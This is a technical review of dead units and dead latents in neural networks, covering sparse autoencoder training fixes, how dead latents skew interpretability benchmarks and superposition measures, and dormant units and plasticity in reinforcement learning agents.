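Centring failed on one middle layer, in the genome model Evo1. It reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Four of the layer's 4,096 principal components account for 99% of its variance. Latents that happen to align with those components have input sums that vary much more, so they rank highest on every input.

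Whitening the activations removed all the dead latents at the start of training. But it changes what the autoencoder learns to reconstruct, because components with very little variance now count as much as the rest.

Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when a layer's effective rank is below about 2% of its width. They define effective rank as the exponential of the spectral entropy of the covariance eigenvalues. All five of their problem cases fall below this threshold, but so do three other layers where centring alone left at most 2.3% of latents dead. A researcher can try centring first and whiten only if many latents are still dead.

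Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found a milder form of the problem in ordinary language models. By their measure, attention outputs use about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. They calculate effective rank from singular values, which gives higher numbers than the eigenvalues Simon and colleagues use. For two directions with variances of 100 and 1, the results are 1.36 and 1.06 respectively.

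The next table shows the share of dead latents in the TopK dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. Each dictionary has 32,768 latents, and a latent is dead if it never fires across 10 million tokens.

| Activations | Effective rank, out of 4,096 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
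| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs always have many more dead latents. But effective rank can't be the whole explanation, because the three residual streams have almost the same rank, yet their share of dead latents at k = 32 ranges from 0.3% to 46%. Wang and colleagues call low rank a root cause in one place, but elsewhere they say the causal mechanism is unresolved, which fits the evidence better.

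Their remedy, active subspace initialisation, starts every latent in the directions where the activations vary most, usually the top 768 principal components. With k = 50, it reduced the number of dead latents in layer 15's attention output from 16,144 to 4. For dictionaries with a million latents, they also used SparseAdam, a version of Adam that does not update a latent's running averages on steps when it has no gradient. Together, the two methods reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%.

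This remedy may also reduce the offset, so its success doesn't show that low rank is the cause. A latent confined to 768 of 4,096 directions can respond only to the part of the mean that lies in them. If the mean points in an unrelated direction, that part is about 43% as long as the full mean, while most of the variance remains. Wang and colleagues started their biases at zero, so the offset could still kill latents. Repeating the comparison on centred activations would separate the two explanations.

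### Feature starvation

Chaudhry and colleagues give a different explanation, called feature starvation, in which latents die because the dictionary's directions overlap. When two directions are nearly parallel, a tiny change in the input can switch the best sparse code from one latent to the other. A single-layer encoder can't follow such jumps, so training pushes the unstable latents below zero.

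Their remedy adds two penalties to the reconstruction error, an L1 penalty with a separate weight for each latent and a squared penalty equal to λ₂ times the sum of the squared latents. They prove that with the squared penalty, moving the input by a distance r moves the best code by at most r/(2√(2λ₂)). At the λ₂ they used for language models, this limit is loose, about 35r. The proof also covers only the best possible code, not how an encoder trains, so it doesn't establish that instability kills latents.

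The next table compares their method with a TopK autoencoder at roughly equal sparsity. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction accounts for.

| Data | Latents firing, about | Dead, TopK | Dead, new method | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, strong overlap | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.47 | 0.51 |
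| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The method usually leaves fewer latents dead, but it reconstructs language model activations less well. On Llama, with about 32 latents firing, it has almost four times as many live latents as TopK but explains less than half as much of the variance. The TopK autoencoders were deliberately trained without AuxK, so their share of dead latents is higher than a normal training run might produce.

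The paper's explanation also conflicts with its formula. It attributes the method's success to heavier penalties on very active latents, but the formula gives the heaviest L1 penalties to the least active ones. The squared penalty does penalize large outputs more, so it may explain the more even use of the dictionary.

The artificial data can't separate the effect of overlap from the effect of offset. Chaudhry and colleagues made the true directions overlap by adding a shared component to all of them. Each example is a sum of 16 directions with positive coefficients between 1 and 3, so the shared component appears in every example and raises the offset from about 0.1 with no overlap to about 9 at the strongest overlap. For 1,024 latents and k = 16, the offset alone should leave about 95% of latents dead at the start, close to the 97.7% measured after training. Their autoencoders also started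 with b at zero. Training on the artificial data with its mean subtracted would show how many latents die from overlap alone.

The Llama result is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' figures. For a residual stream in the middle of the same model, with k = 128, they found 0.44% of 65,536 latents dead, whereas Chaudhry and colleagues found 80% of 131,072 dead. Chaudhry and colleagues used a learning rate 12.5 times as high, trained for half as long, and initialised the encoder differently. They also used a longer counting window, but that can only lower the count of dead latents. Any of the other three differences could matter, because the share of dead latents depends on the training run as well as the layer under study.

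### The size of the dictionary

Researchers usually describe an autoencoder by its total number of latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, for example, reports that its quality measures generally improve as the total rises. The total is a good guide to capacity only if most of the latents are live. Wang and colleagues' results at k = 32 show how far the total can exceed the number of live latents.

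| Latents in the dictionary | Live, layer 15 attention output | Live, layer 23 residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 5,128 | 16,363 |
| 32,768 | 6,600 | 32,683 |
| 65,536 | 8,376 | 64,651 |

Making the dictionary four times as large gives about four times as many live latents for the residual stream, but only 1.6 times as many for the attention output. A researcher who compared the two sites at 65,536 latents would be comparing two dictionaries, one with almost eight times as many live latents as the other. If the attention dictionary seemed to contain fewer kinds of concept, the reason might be how the autoencoder was trained rather than the model itself.

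Dead latents can also make tests that remove a fixed number of latents much more drastic. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a test that finds the latents most important for recognising a class, sets up to 500 of them to zero, and measures the damage. In a dictionary of 8,192 latents, 500 is 6% of the total, but if only 1,400 are live, it is 36% of the live ones.

A dictionary with more live latents isn't necessarily better. In layer 7's attention output, AuxK left 98 latents dead and active subspace initialisation left 5,308, yet active subspace initialisation gave the lower reconstruction error (0.289 against 0.298). Wang and colleagues conclude that the latents AuxK revives contribute little to reconstruction. Reporting the live count with the reconstruction error and the average number of latents firing avoids favouring either kind of dictionary.

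The last of these is needed because an autoencoder can avoid dead latents by giving up sparsity. Simon and colleagues also tested centring with JumpReLU autoencoders, which use a learned threshold instead of a fixed k. On Evo1 and AlphaFold3, no latents were dead, but more than 640 fired on each input, compared with a target of 64.

### Latents that are always on

The same offset that stops some latents from firing also keeps others constantly active. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses "dead features" to describe a dictionary in which a few latents fire on every example and the rest are largely unused.

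Always-on latents make a dictionary look less sparse than it is. Suppose 64 latents fire on each input, and 40 of them are the same every time. Those 40 mainly reproduce the mean, which the bias b could do without them. Only the other 24 change with the input, so comparing this dictionary with a centred one at "64 active latents" is misleading. An always-on latent may still carry information in how strongly it fires, so its variance is worth checking before dismissing it.

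Setting an always-on latent to zero also removes part of the mean activation, so the resulting damage may be weak evidence about any concept. Replacing the latent with its average output is a better test, as it is for a constant unit in the model itself.

### Scores that leave out dead latents

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe what makes a latent fire and another to test the description. In *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of autoencoder tests, the second model is given 14 text sequences for each latent. Ten are random, two contain the latent's strongest activations, and two come from a sample that favours strong activations. The score is how accurately the model predicts which sequences make the latent fire.

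A dead latent has no activating sequences, so there is nothing to describe. Including it anyway would make the scores less informative, because a judge that always answered "doesn't fire" would be right every time. It therefore makes sense to exclude dead latents, but the average score then covers only the live ones.

Suppose two dictionaries each have 8,192 latents. The first has 1,400 live latents with an average score of 0.85, and the second has 8,000 with an average of 0.80. The first has the higher published average, but if half of the live latents in each have a clear meaning, it offers 700 usable latents and the second offers 4,000. Counting dead latents as zero would reverse the ranking, to 0.15 and 0.78, but it would combine the number of live latents and their average score into one number. Publishing both is clearer.

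Dead latents can also make the sample size misleading. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that SAEBench, by default, picks the latents to score uniformly at random. The sample can therefore include dead latents, just as a random sample of units for a probe can include dead units. If 83% of a dictionary is dead, only about 170 of 1,000 sampled latents can receive a score. Drawing replacements restores the sample size but hides how many latents were unusable.

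*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that it follows the SAEBench method and starts with more than 100 candidate latents per group so that 100 remain after filtering. The filter hides each latent's strongest activations and drops any latent that has no others. This removes dead latents and also live ones that fire only a handful of times, so the average is skewed towards latents that fire more often.

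The average interpretability of live latents can depend heavily on which firing rates the sample includes. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, found almost no clearly interpretable latents among those that fire most often. An early comparison in that study found no link between interpretability and stability, because it drew both groups from these frequently firing latents.

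Excluding dead latents does little harm when there are few of them and the paper gives the number. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) labelled latents from a set of 131,072, using the five tokens that activated each one most strongly in 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text. About 1% never fired and got no label. The analysis used only the ten most active latents in each stretch of text, so the unlabelled latents could not have affected it.

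Whether a latent counts as dead or rare still depends on the counting rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests treating a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than 0.01% of inputs. A latent that fires 900 times in 10 million tokens is dead by that rule but live by Wang and colleagues'. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, found that many of its "dead" latents did fire, but too rarely to show up in its counting window of a million samples. A latent for a rare concept would look the same. Before excluding such latents, a researcher can run more data through the autoencoder and inspect the few examples that activate them.

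### Do dead units in the model cause dead latents?

A researcher can train an autoencoder directly on a layer's feedforward units, some of which may be dead. The offset formula predicts that these dead inputs won't cause dead latents at the start of training. A dead unit adds nothing to the mean or the variance, so γ stays the same. The encoder weights on that unit always multiply zero, so if the weight vectors have a fixed length, the constant and varying parts of the input sum shrink in the same proportion and their ratio doesn't change.

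Wang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Dead units lower a layer's effective rank relative to its width, and the researchers found more dead latents where that rank was lower. But they counted dead latents for attention outputs, feedforward outputs and residual streams, where a dead unit doesn't appear as a column of zeros.

The closest direct evidence is in an appendix to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). For residual streams, latents didn't start to die until the dictionary was at least four times as large as the layer. For feedforward layers, many latents were dead even without a sparsity penalty. The paper attributes this to the activation function, which leaves much of the input space unused, so a latent can get stuck where it rarely fires. This could happen even if every unit in the layer were live, because ReLU outputs are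 never negative and GELU outputs never go far below zero. The result therefore shows that feedforward layers are difficult for autoencoders, but not that dead units are the reason.

Training two autoencoders on the same layer could show whether dead inputs cause dead latents. A suitable layer would have many dead units, such as the first block of Wild and Anderson's transformer, where about 87% were silent. One autoencoder would be trained on all the units and the other on only the live ones, with the same number of latents, the same k and separately tuned learning rates. If the second has far fewer dead latents across several random seeds, the dead inputs were causing latents to die during training. If the two have similar numbers, the cause must lie in the activity of the live units or in the training settings.

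## How do dead units affect claims about how many features a network holds?

A claim of superposition compares the number of features a layer represents with the number of dimensions it has. The number of features is hard to estimate and gets most of the attention, while the number of dimensions is usually taken from the model's published width, which includes any dead units. If 70% of a layer's 4,096 units are dead, its activations vary in at most 1,229 dimensions, so a feature count that seems small relative to the full width may exceed the number of dimensions available.

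*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition of superposition. The features' directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still be able to read each feature back with little error. A layer doesn't meet this definition just because its neurons respond to several features. For example, two features in a two-neuron layer can lie at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the layer's two dimensions hold only two features.

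### Features per unit

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features with a sparse autoencoder. They add up each latent's activations over a dataset and divide by the total for all latents, which gives latent i a share p_i. Then

F = exp(−sum of p_i ln p_i)

ψ = F ÷ N

where F is the number of "effective features" and N is the number of units in the layer. They treat ψ above 1 as superposition.

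If n latents are equally active, F is n. If four latents have 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% shares of the total activity, F is about 3.4, because the less active latents count for less. A dead latent has a share of zero, so it does not change F. In one feedforward layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 of the autoencoder's 32,768 latents fired, and F was 5,600.

Dead latents can still lower F indirectly, because F can't exceed the number of live latents. If poor training leaves an autoencoder with 1,400 live latents, F is at most 1,400, even if the layer represents more features.

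Latents that are always on can lower F even more. If 1,000 latents are equally active, F is 1,000, but adding one latent that fires on every input and accounts for half of the total activation cuts F to 63. This is a risk for the autoencoders that Bereska and colleagues trained themselves, which have no decoder bias and so must use latents to reproduce the layer's mean activation.

Dead units have the opposite relation to the formula. They leave F alone but count in full towards N. In the layer with 4,096 units, suppose F is 2,000:

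- By nominal width, ψ = 2,000 ÷ 4,096 = 0.49, so the layer seems to have twice as many units as it needs.
- By live width, ψ = 2,000 ÷ 1,229 = 1.63, so the features have to share dimensions.

Dividing by live units instead of all units multiplies ψ by 1/(1 − D), where D is the dead share. A nominal ψ below 1 therefore rises above 1 whenever D is greater than 1 − ψ. For example, a nominal ψ of 0.9 rises above 1 if slightly more than 10% of units are dead.

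The overlap in this example can be small. Shi and colleagues review a bound which implies that if 2,000 directions share 1,229 dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine similarity of 0.018 or more in absolute value. Two directions with a similarity of 0.018 are nearly perpendicular, so a ψ of 1.63 shows that some interference is unavoidable but doesn't show that it is harmful.

### Which width should it be?

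Both widths are correct, but they measure different things. The rank in the table is the number of independent directions in which the layer's activations vary. We assume it is 800 here because some live units repeat others.

| Divide by | ψ if F = 2,000 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All units (4,096) | 0.49 | How many features does the layer hold for its size and cost? |
| Live units (1,229) | 1.63 | How many features are there for each unit that responds to these data? |
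| Rank (800) | 2.5 | Do the features have to overlap? |

The rank gives the strictest test of overlap, and it cannot exceed the number of live units. An effective rank such as the participation ratio is a poor substitute because it gives little weight to weak directions that can still hold features.

The live count and F have to come from the same data. A researcher who measured F on a broad sample of text but counted live units only on film reviews would overestimate ψ, because the denominator would omit units that fire only on other text.

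Dead units don't inflate the denominator for a block's output. Bereska and colleagues report that one early feedforward layer of Pythia-70M has 20 times as many effective features as neurons. This matches the 10,000 features given in one of their captions divided by the 512 coordinates that the block writes to. With the 5,600 features given in their text, the ratio is 11. Dividing the same two counts by the block's 2,048 hidden units gives 4.9 and 2.7. All four ratios are above 1, so this measure indicates superposition in every case, but its apparent extent varies more than sevenfold.

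Their main check of the measure could not have revealed a problem with dead units, because it used neurons with no activation function, which cannot get stuck at zero. They trained 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five of these neurons, and the autoencoder-based ψ had a correlation of 0.94 with the value calculated from the toy models' weights.

Bereska and colleagues recommend using ψ to compare networks measured in the same way, rather than as a literal count of features. This is sensible because F also depends on the autoencoder's settings. But two networks with the same width and autoencoder settings can still have different numbers of live units.

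Dead units could matter when interpreting Bereska and colleagues' results on adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. Wide networks gained effective features on simple tasks, but the number of effective features (F) fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks, and the narrowest networks lost features on every task. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with limited capacity prune their features.

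Unit death could produce a similar fall. Suppose a layer has 32 live units and 40 effective features, and adversarial training leaves it with 16 live units and 20 features. Dividing features by the nominal width of 32 gives a ψ that falls from 1.25 to 0.63, which looks like an end to superposition. Dividing by the number of live units gives 1.25 both before and after training. The paper uses nominal width and doesn't count dead units, so its results can't confirm or rule out this explanation. Counting live units before and after training would test it.

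A ψ below 1 is also weaker evidence against superposition than it seems, even with no dead units. Bereska and colleagues describe a network that uses 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones, because most of the features are rarely active. They interpret F as the number of neurons needed to avoid interference. But in a layer of 100 units, ψ would be 0.5 even though 1,000 separate directions can't all be at right angles. Toy models also store rare features in superposition most readily, so a measure that discounts those features can miss much of the superposition.

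### How much of a dimension does one feature own?

Another approach scores each feature separately. In the toy models, a layer's activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. If w_i is the direction of feature i, its dimensionality is

D_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ ÷ sum over j of (w_i · w_j)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1. Two features that point in exactly opposite directions score 1/2 each. Three features of equal length, spaced 120° apart in a plane, score 2/3 each, which adds up to the plane's two dimensions.

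Dead units don't change these scores, because their entries in every feature direction are zero. Shi and colleagues note that the scores can't add up to more than the rank of the feature directions, and this rank can't exceed the number of live units. Adding eight dead units to the example with three features would leave the total at two.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), an audit of methods for recovering features, reports that this measure can give a high score to a feature whose vector is almost zero. For example, in a two-dimensional layer with feature vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.000001, 0.000001), the third feature scores 1.0, as if it had a dimension to itself.

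However, the audit's formula has ‖w_i‖² in the numerator, where the original has ‖w_i‖⁴. The original formula gives the negligible feature a score of about 0.000000000002, so this example reveals a flaw only in the audit's version. The original fails in a narrower case, when a faint feature has a dimension that no other feature uses.

| Feature | Squared length | Original formula | Audit's formula |
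|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, at right angles to the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negligible, overlapping two normal features | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 1 |
| Negligible, alone in its dimension | 10⁻¹² | 1 | 10¹² |
| One of 160 features in 20 dimensions | 1.40 | about 0.11 | about 0.08 |

The third row could easily describe a nearly dead unit. If only one faint feature moves the unit, the original formula assigns that feature a full dimension. Adding up the scores would then overstate how many dimensions the layer meaningfully uses. Bal's remedy of checking each feature's length alongside its score is therefore worthwhile with either formula.

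The last row comes from the audit's own experiments. Bal trained toy models with 20 hidden dimensions and up to 160 features, and treated any feature that scored below 0.1 as possibly dropped. In the most crowded and sparse setting, all 160 features scored about 0.08. Their lengths showed that the model represented all of them, so Bal calls this a third regime, "diffuse sharing". The features would score about 0.11 by the original formula, which is above the cut-off, so they would count as ordinary superposition.

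Feature counts can also be inflated. Another of Bal's models had eight dimensions in which to represent 32 features, and it dropped the ten least important during training. Dividing 32 by eight gives four features per dimension, but the model represented only 22 features, or 2.75 per dimension.

Bal then trained sparse autoencoders on that model and counted a true feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched features had a matching latent that never fired when the feature was present. In a well-trained one, two of 22 did. Ignoring the sign explains some of these failures, because a latent that matches two features pointing in opposite directions can fire for only one of them. A count based on directions can therefore include features that the autoencoder's activations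 never indicate. F avoids this error because it uses activations.

The same problem appeared on a small scale in a published autoencoder for GPT-2. Bal matched seven of 83 concepts to a latent, but in one of those matches the latent had no causal effect. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Spare capacity or stranded units?

A low nominal ψ could mean that a layer has more capacity than it needs. Early layers might have many dead units because they have few concepts to store. This would extend Voita and colleagues' explanation for the OPT models, where early layers mostly detect a limited set of words and short phrases. Alternatively, the units may have stopped firing during training for reasons unrelated to how many concepts the layer needed to store, in which case the layer could have used them.

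Measurements from Pythia-70M give the first hypothesis mixed support. F was highest in the second of the model's six feedforward blocks, which counts against the idea that early layers generally have few features. But F was lower in the first block, and in the six-layer model that Wild and Anderson trained, the first block had by far the most silent units. Both results would fit a first block with few concepts. The comparison is loose because the models differ and F describes block outputs in a GELU model.

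Other results suggest that stranding is at least part of the explanation. In Wild and Anderson's experiments, a higher peak learning rate left fewer first-block units in use, which the number of concepts in the text can't explain. Their narrower model also supports stranding. If the original first block had used so few units because it needed no more, a new first block with only that many units should have used nearly all of them, but it used less than a fifth. However, all six blocks were narrowed together, and narrowing the later ones may have changed what the first had to do.

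Experiments that change one thing at a time would separate the hypotheses better.

| Experiment | If the layer has few concepts | If training stranded the units |
|---|---|---|
| Widen only this layer and retrain | The number of live units stays about the same | The number of live units grows with the width |
| Restart the dead units with weights that make them fire, then keep training | They copy other units or fall silent again, and the error doesn't improve | They take on new features, and the error falls further than without the restart |
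| Retrain on text with many more words and languages | More units stay live | The number of live units changes little |
| Compare F with the number of live units | F is at or below the live count | F is above the live count |

The most direct test is to restart the dead units, which gives the layer the missing capacity, and measure whether the error falls. Extra training alone would probably lower the error a little, so the test needs a control run with the same extra training but without restarting the units.

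Comparing F with the live count takes the least compute, because it needs no retraining. The layer with a ψ of 0.49 by nominal width and 1.63 by live width would be a candidate for stranding, since its features share dimensions while most of its units do nothing. Bal's toy models partly support this reading, because when 20 features had 20 dimensions available, each feature got its own dimension in the fully trained models, however sparse the features were.

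That comparison works only if the model has trained for long enough. In the sparsest setting, Bal's scores classed about 82% of the features as sharing dimensions after 1,500 steps, although there was room for all of them, and none after 8,000 steps. Sparse features appear in few batches, so the model learns them slowly. A large language model may likewise have rare features that still overlap only because they appeared too rarely in its training.

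Algorithmic tasks provide a clearer example of spare room. Bereska and colleagues gradually compressed the residual stream of a transformer compiled from a short program that reverses a sequence. The stream had 45 dimensions, but F was only about 12. Performance held until the number of dimensions reached F, then declined and eventually collapsed, which shows that the dimensions removed before that point were spare. These were residual dimensions in a program of known size, so the result doesn't show whether dead units in a language model are spare too.

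### Neurons with one main job

In late 2026, several researchers argued that single neurons are easier to interpret than the theory of superposition had led many to expect. Each neuron has two "poles", one for each sign of its output. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about another 7% have two related jobs, though these figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count.

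Using poles as the denominator affects feature counts. Suppose a neuron's positive output stands for one concept and its negative output for an unrelated one. Each pole has one job, but the neuron holds two features in one dimension. By Shi and colleagues' definition, this is superposition as long as a decoder can tell the features apart. In their example, each feature is present on 1% of inputs, and a ReLU decoder recovers 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder recovers half. A layer could therefore have one job per pole and a ψ close to 2.

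Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the model's output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their figure is a share of cases and Cammarata's is a share of poles, so neither gives the number of features per live unit. To adjust either figure for dead units, we would need to count silent neurons or poles under that study's own rule. The adjustment might be small in models with SiLU gates, where Singh and Sajjad found almost no inactive units, but one pole of a neuron can be silent while the other is active.

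A related dispute shows how much the choice of denominator can change such results. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, studied a model that sends each token to a few "experts", separate groups of feedforward neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The neurons kept could differ from token to token, so the 92.2% measures activation sparsity, not the share of dead neurons.

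The remaining 7.8% is 320 of 4,096 neurons. But the experiment left intact a shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026) calculates in the forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the share kept is about 18% when that expert is included. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% of them gives the same rise in loss.

The post also reports tests of 23 open models, which show that the share of neurons needed per token can fall while the number rises. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The larger model is sparser, but a researcher who wants to explain one of its predictions has about 20 times as many neurons to examine.

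Cammarata's essay also complicates the test for stranded units. It argues that when a network has less room, its neurons represent coarser concepts instead of packing unrelated ones together, so one neuron might cover many kinds of car. If so, a layer that lost units during training could hold fewer, broader features, and F could stay below the live count even though the layer would have used the missing units. Restarting the dead units would still reveal the loss, because the broad features should then split into finer ones and the error should fall.

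## Does the number of live units measure learning ability or task difficulty?

Reinforcement learning researchers often treat a falling number of live units as a sign that a network is losing plasticity, its ability to keep learning. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treated the number as a measure of a game's complexity, but withdrew that interpretation four months later. Neither use is reliable for comparing networks or tasks, although a change in the number within one training run can be a useful warning.

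### Dormant units in game-playing agents

Sokar and colleagues mostly studied DQN, an agent that estimates the future reward of each possible action. The share of dormant units, those with no output (τ = 0), rose steadily as DQN agents trained. This seems to happen mainly because DQN learns from targets that include its own estimates, which keep changing. The dormant share still rose when agents trained on a fixed store of past moves, but it fell when the targets were fixed too. Similarly, an image classifier's dormant share fell with fixed labels and jumped each time the researchers reshuffled them.

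Most dormant units stayed dormant, and deleting them during training didn't change the agents' scores. So the units were contributing little at the time, but the agents might still have learned better if they had been working. To find out, Sokar and colleagues developed ReDo, which regularly gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. Restarting a completely silent unit this way leaves the network's output unchanged.

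ReDo helped most when agents trained heavily on little data. DQN normally makes one training update for every four steps of play. Making one update per step left more units dormant and lowered scores across 17 Atari games. ReDo prevented this drop in scores.

This is good evidence that resetting dormant units helps these agents, but weaker evidence that dormancy caused the low scores. Resetting random units or the most active ones ruined performance, so dormant units are safer to reset than either. But the benefit could come partly from the fresh weights. In another test, a trained network with many dormant units got worse at copying a strong agent while a newly initialised network improved, but the two networks also differed in everything else that training changes.

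Other results from the same study show that the number of live units tracks learning only loosely. When Sokar and colleagues made DQN's layers two or four times as wide, the dormant share stayed about the same, so the number of live units must have roughly doubled or quadrupled. Yet scores rose only slightly and stayed well below those of a normal-width agent with ReDo. Units also went dormant in agents controlling simulated robots, but ReDo brought no gain at the usual network size. With layers half as wide, the average return on one task rose from 3,964 ± 953 to 4,472 ± 648 with ReDo, but the margins are wide enough that the gain could be noise.

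### Where dormant units gather

A single percentage for a whole network can hide large differences between layers. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a stronger variant of DQN, with layers four times as wide as usual, on 20 Atari games. The convolutional layers that process the image (the encoder) had few dormant units, while the dense layer that receives the encoder's output had many. Widening only that dense layer hurt scores about as much as widening the whole network.

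To remedy this, they averaged each of the encoder's feature maps over all image positions. With 10-by-10 maps, this gives the dense layer one hundredth as many inputs. The agents then had fewer dormant units and higher scores. Having fewer inputs could explain both changes, so the experiment doesn't show that the additional working units improved the scores.

The pattern may not be general. In the game Breakout, Norton's smaller agents with trained encoders had a median of 53 live units out of 64 in the first dense layer and 56 in the next. Norton used a different training method, so the results don't contradict each other.

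### Measuring plasticity directly

In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, which predates the paper on reshuffled labels, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether inactive units predict a loss of plasticity. They trained 128 DQN agents on simple tasks in which an agent sees an image and earns a reward for choosing the right label. Every 5,000 steps, they copied each agent's network and trained the copy to fit new random functions of the images, for 2,000 steps each. A larger final error meant less plasticity.

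One study compared plasticity with the size of the weights, the rank of the weight matrices, the rank of the features and the number of inactive units. Each correlated positively with plasticity in some tasks and negatively in others. For inactive units, the sign depended on how the task gave rewards. The correlations were weak, and networks often lost plasticity without having units stuck at zero. The paper's text refers to the number of saturated units, but a caption refers to "sparsity", which could mean the share of zero outputs instead, so the exact measure is unclear.

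A quantity can be a cause of plasticity loss even if its correlation with plasticity changes sign, because other causes can mask its effect. Lyle and colleagues argue otherwise, but a network whose hidden units are all dead can't learn, whatever the correlation across 128 agents. Their 2024 paper makes a similar point about large weights, which can harm plasticity without correlating with it consistently. The 2023 experiment therefore shows that the number of inactive units is a poor measure of plasticity, but it doesn't show that inactive units are harmless.

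A network can also lose plasticity in a way that a dead-unit count isn't designed to detect. In the 2024 paper, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on random targets with a constant added, then gave them new targets. The larger the constant, the worse the networks learned the new targets. The networks had stored the constant as one very large, nearly constant direction in their features. Without layer normalisation, raising the average target from 0 to 100 increased the largest singular value of the features from about a thousand to about a hundred million.

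### Units that never switch off

A ReLU unit that always fires, or "zombie unit", is live by any counting rule but adds no nonlinearity. If a layer of 100 units has 10 that never fire, 80 that always fire and 10 that switch on and off, it has 90 live units but behaves almost like a linear layer.

The 2024 paper suggests that counting zombie units can reveal more than counting dead ones. Lyle and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on a series of changing tasks with four activation functions. Dead or dormant units appeared only with ReLU and GELU, but networks with the other two functions also lost plasticity. Some networks with many zombie units never did better than guessing. Within a training run, the number of zombie units rose and fell with the error, and it tracked performance much more closely than the number of dead units in the last hidden layer did.

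These are still correlations, and Lyle and colleagues warn that the raw numbers aren't necessarily useful for comparing architectures. They also tried creating zombie units by making every weight in a small network positive before training. The network apparently failed to learn in 2,000 steps. (They write that its "performance" never decreased, but presumably mean its error.) But all-positive weights also make the units respond alike and give their outputs a large mean, so the loss of nonlinearity may not have caused the failure.

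### Gradients instead of activations

Another option is to measure how much training signal each unit receives. Norton reports that Liu and others (2025) recommend this because activation-based measures of dormancy lose statistical power in more complex architectures.

Measures based on activations and measures based on gradients can disagree about the same unit. Immediately after ReDo restarts a unit, the unit may fire on many inputs, so it is live by an activation count. But its outgoing weights are zero, so its incoming weights have no gradient until the outgoing weights change. The unit would therefore be inactive by a measure based on the gradients of its incoming weights.

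Gradient measures can also miscount live units. They may miss a zombie unit because it can receive a normal gradient. And because gradients shrink throughout a network as its error falls, a fixed cut-off could make a network that has finished learning its task seem to have lost most of its units.

### Reading the count as a game's complexity

The agents in Norton's first paper had a frozen random encoder, whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights. The encoder turned each stack of four screens into 3,136 numbers, which fed a trained layer of 64 ReLU units. A unit counted as live if its average output was above 0.01. The table lists the live-unit counts, Norton's rough estimate of how many variables describe each game, and two measurements from the later paper.

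| Game | Estimated variables | Live units, of 64 | Pixel values that change | Median offset after the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 5 | 1 to 11 | 6.3% | 27.5 |
| Breakout | 20 | 17 to 26 | 16.5% | 2.9 |
| Space Invaders | Over 40 | 42 | 31.5% | 1.3 |

Agents with trained encoders kept 52 to 64 units live in these games. Norton concluded that a frozen encoder forces the next layer to use only as many units as the game requires. But the game with the largest offset also has the fewest live units. Pong's offset comes from its static background, and a random encoder passes it on almost unchanged.

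The first paper's other evidence was weaker than it seemed. A fourth game, Freeway, has an estimated 10 to 15 variables, but agents trained on it kept only 2 to 5 live units. Norton treated Freeway as an exception because an agent can score well by always pressing "up".

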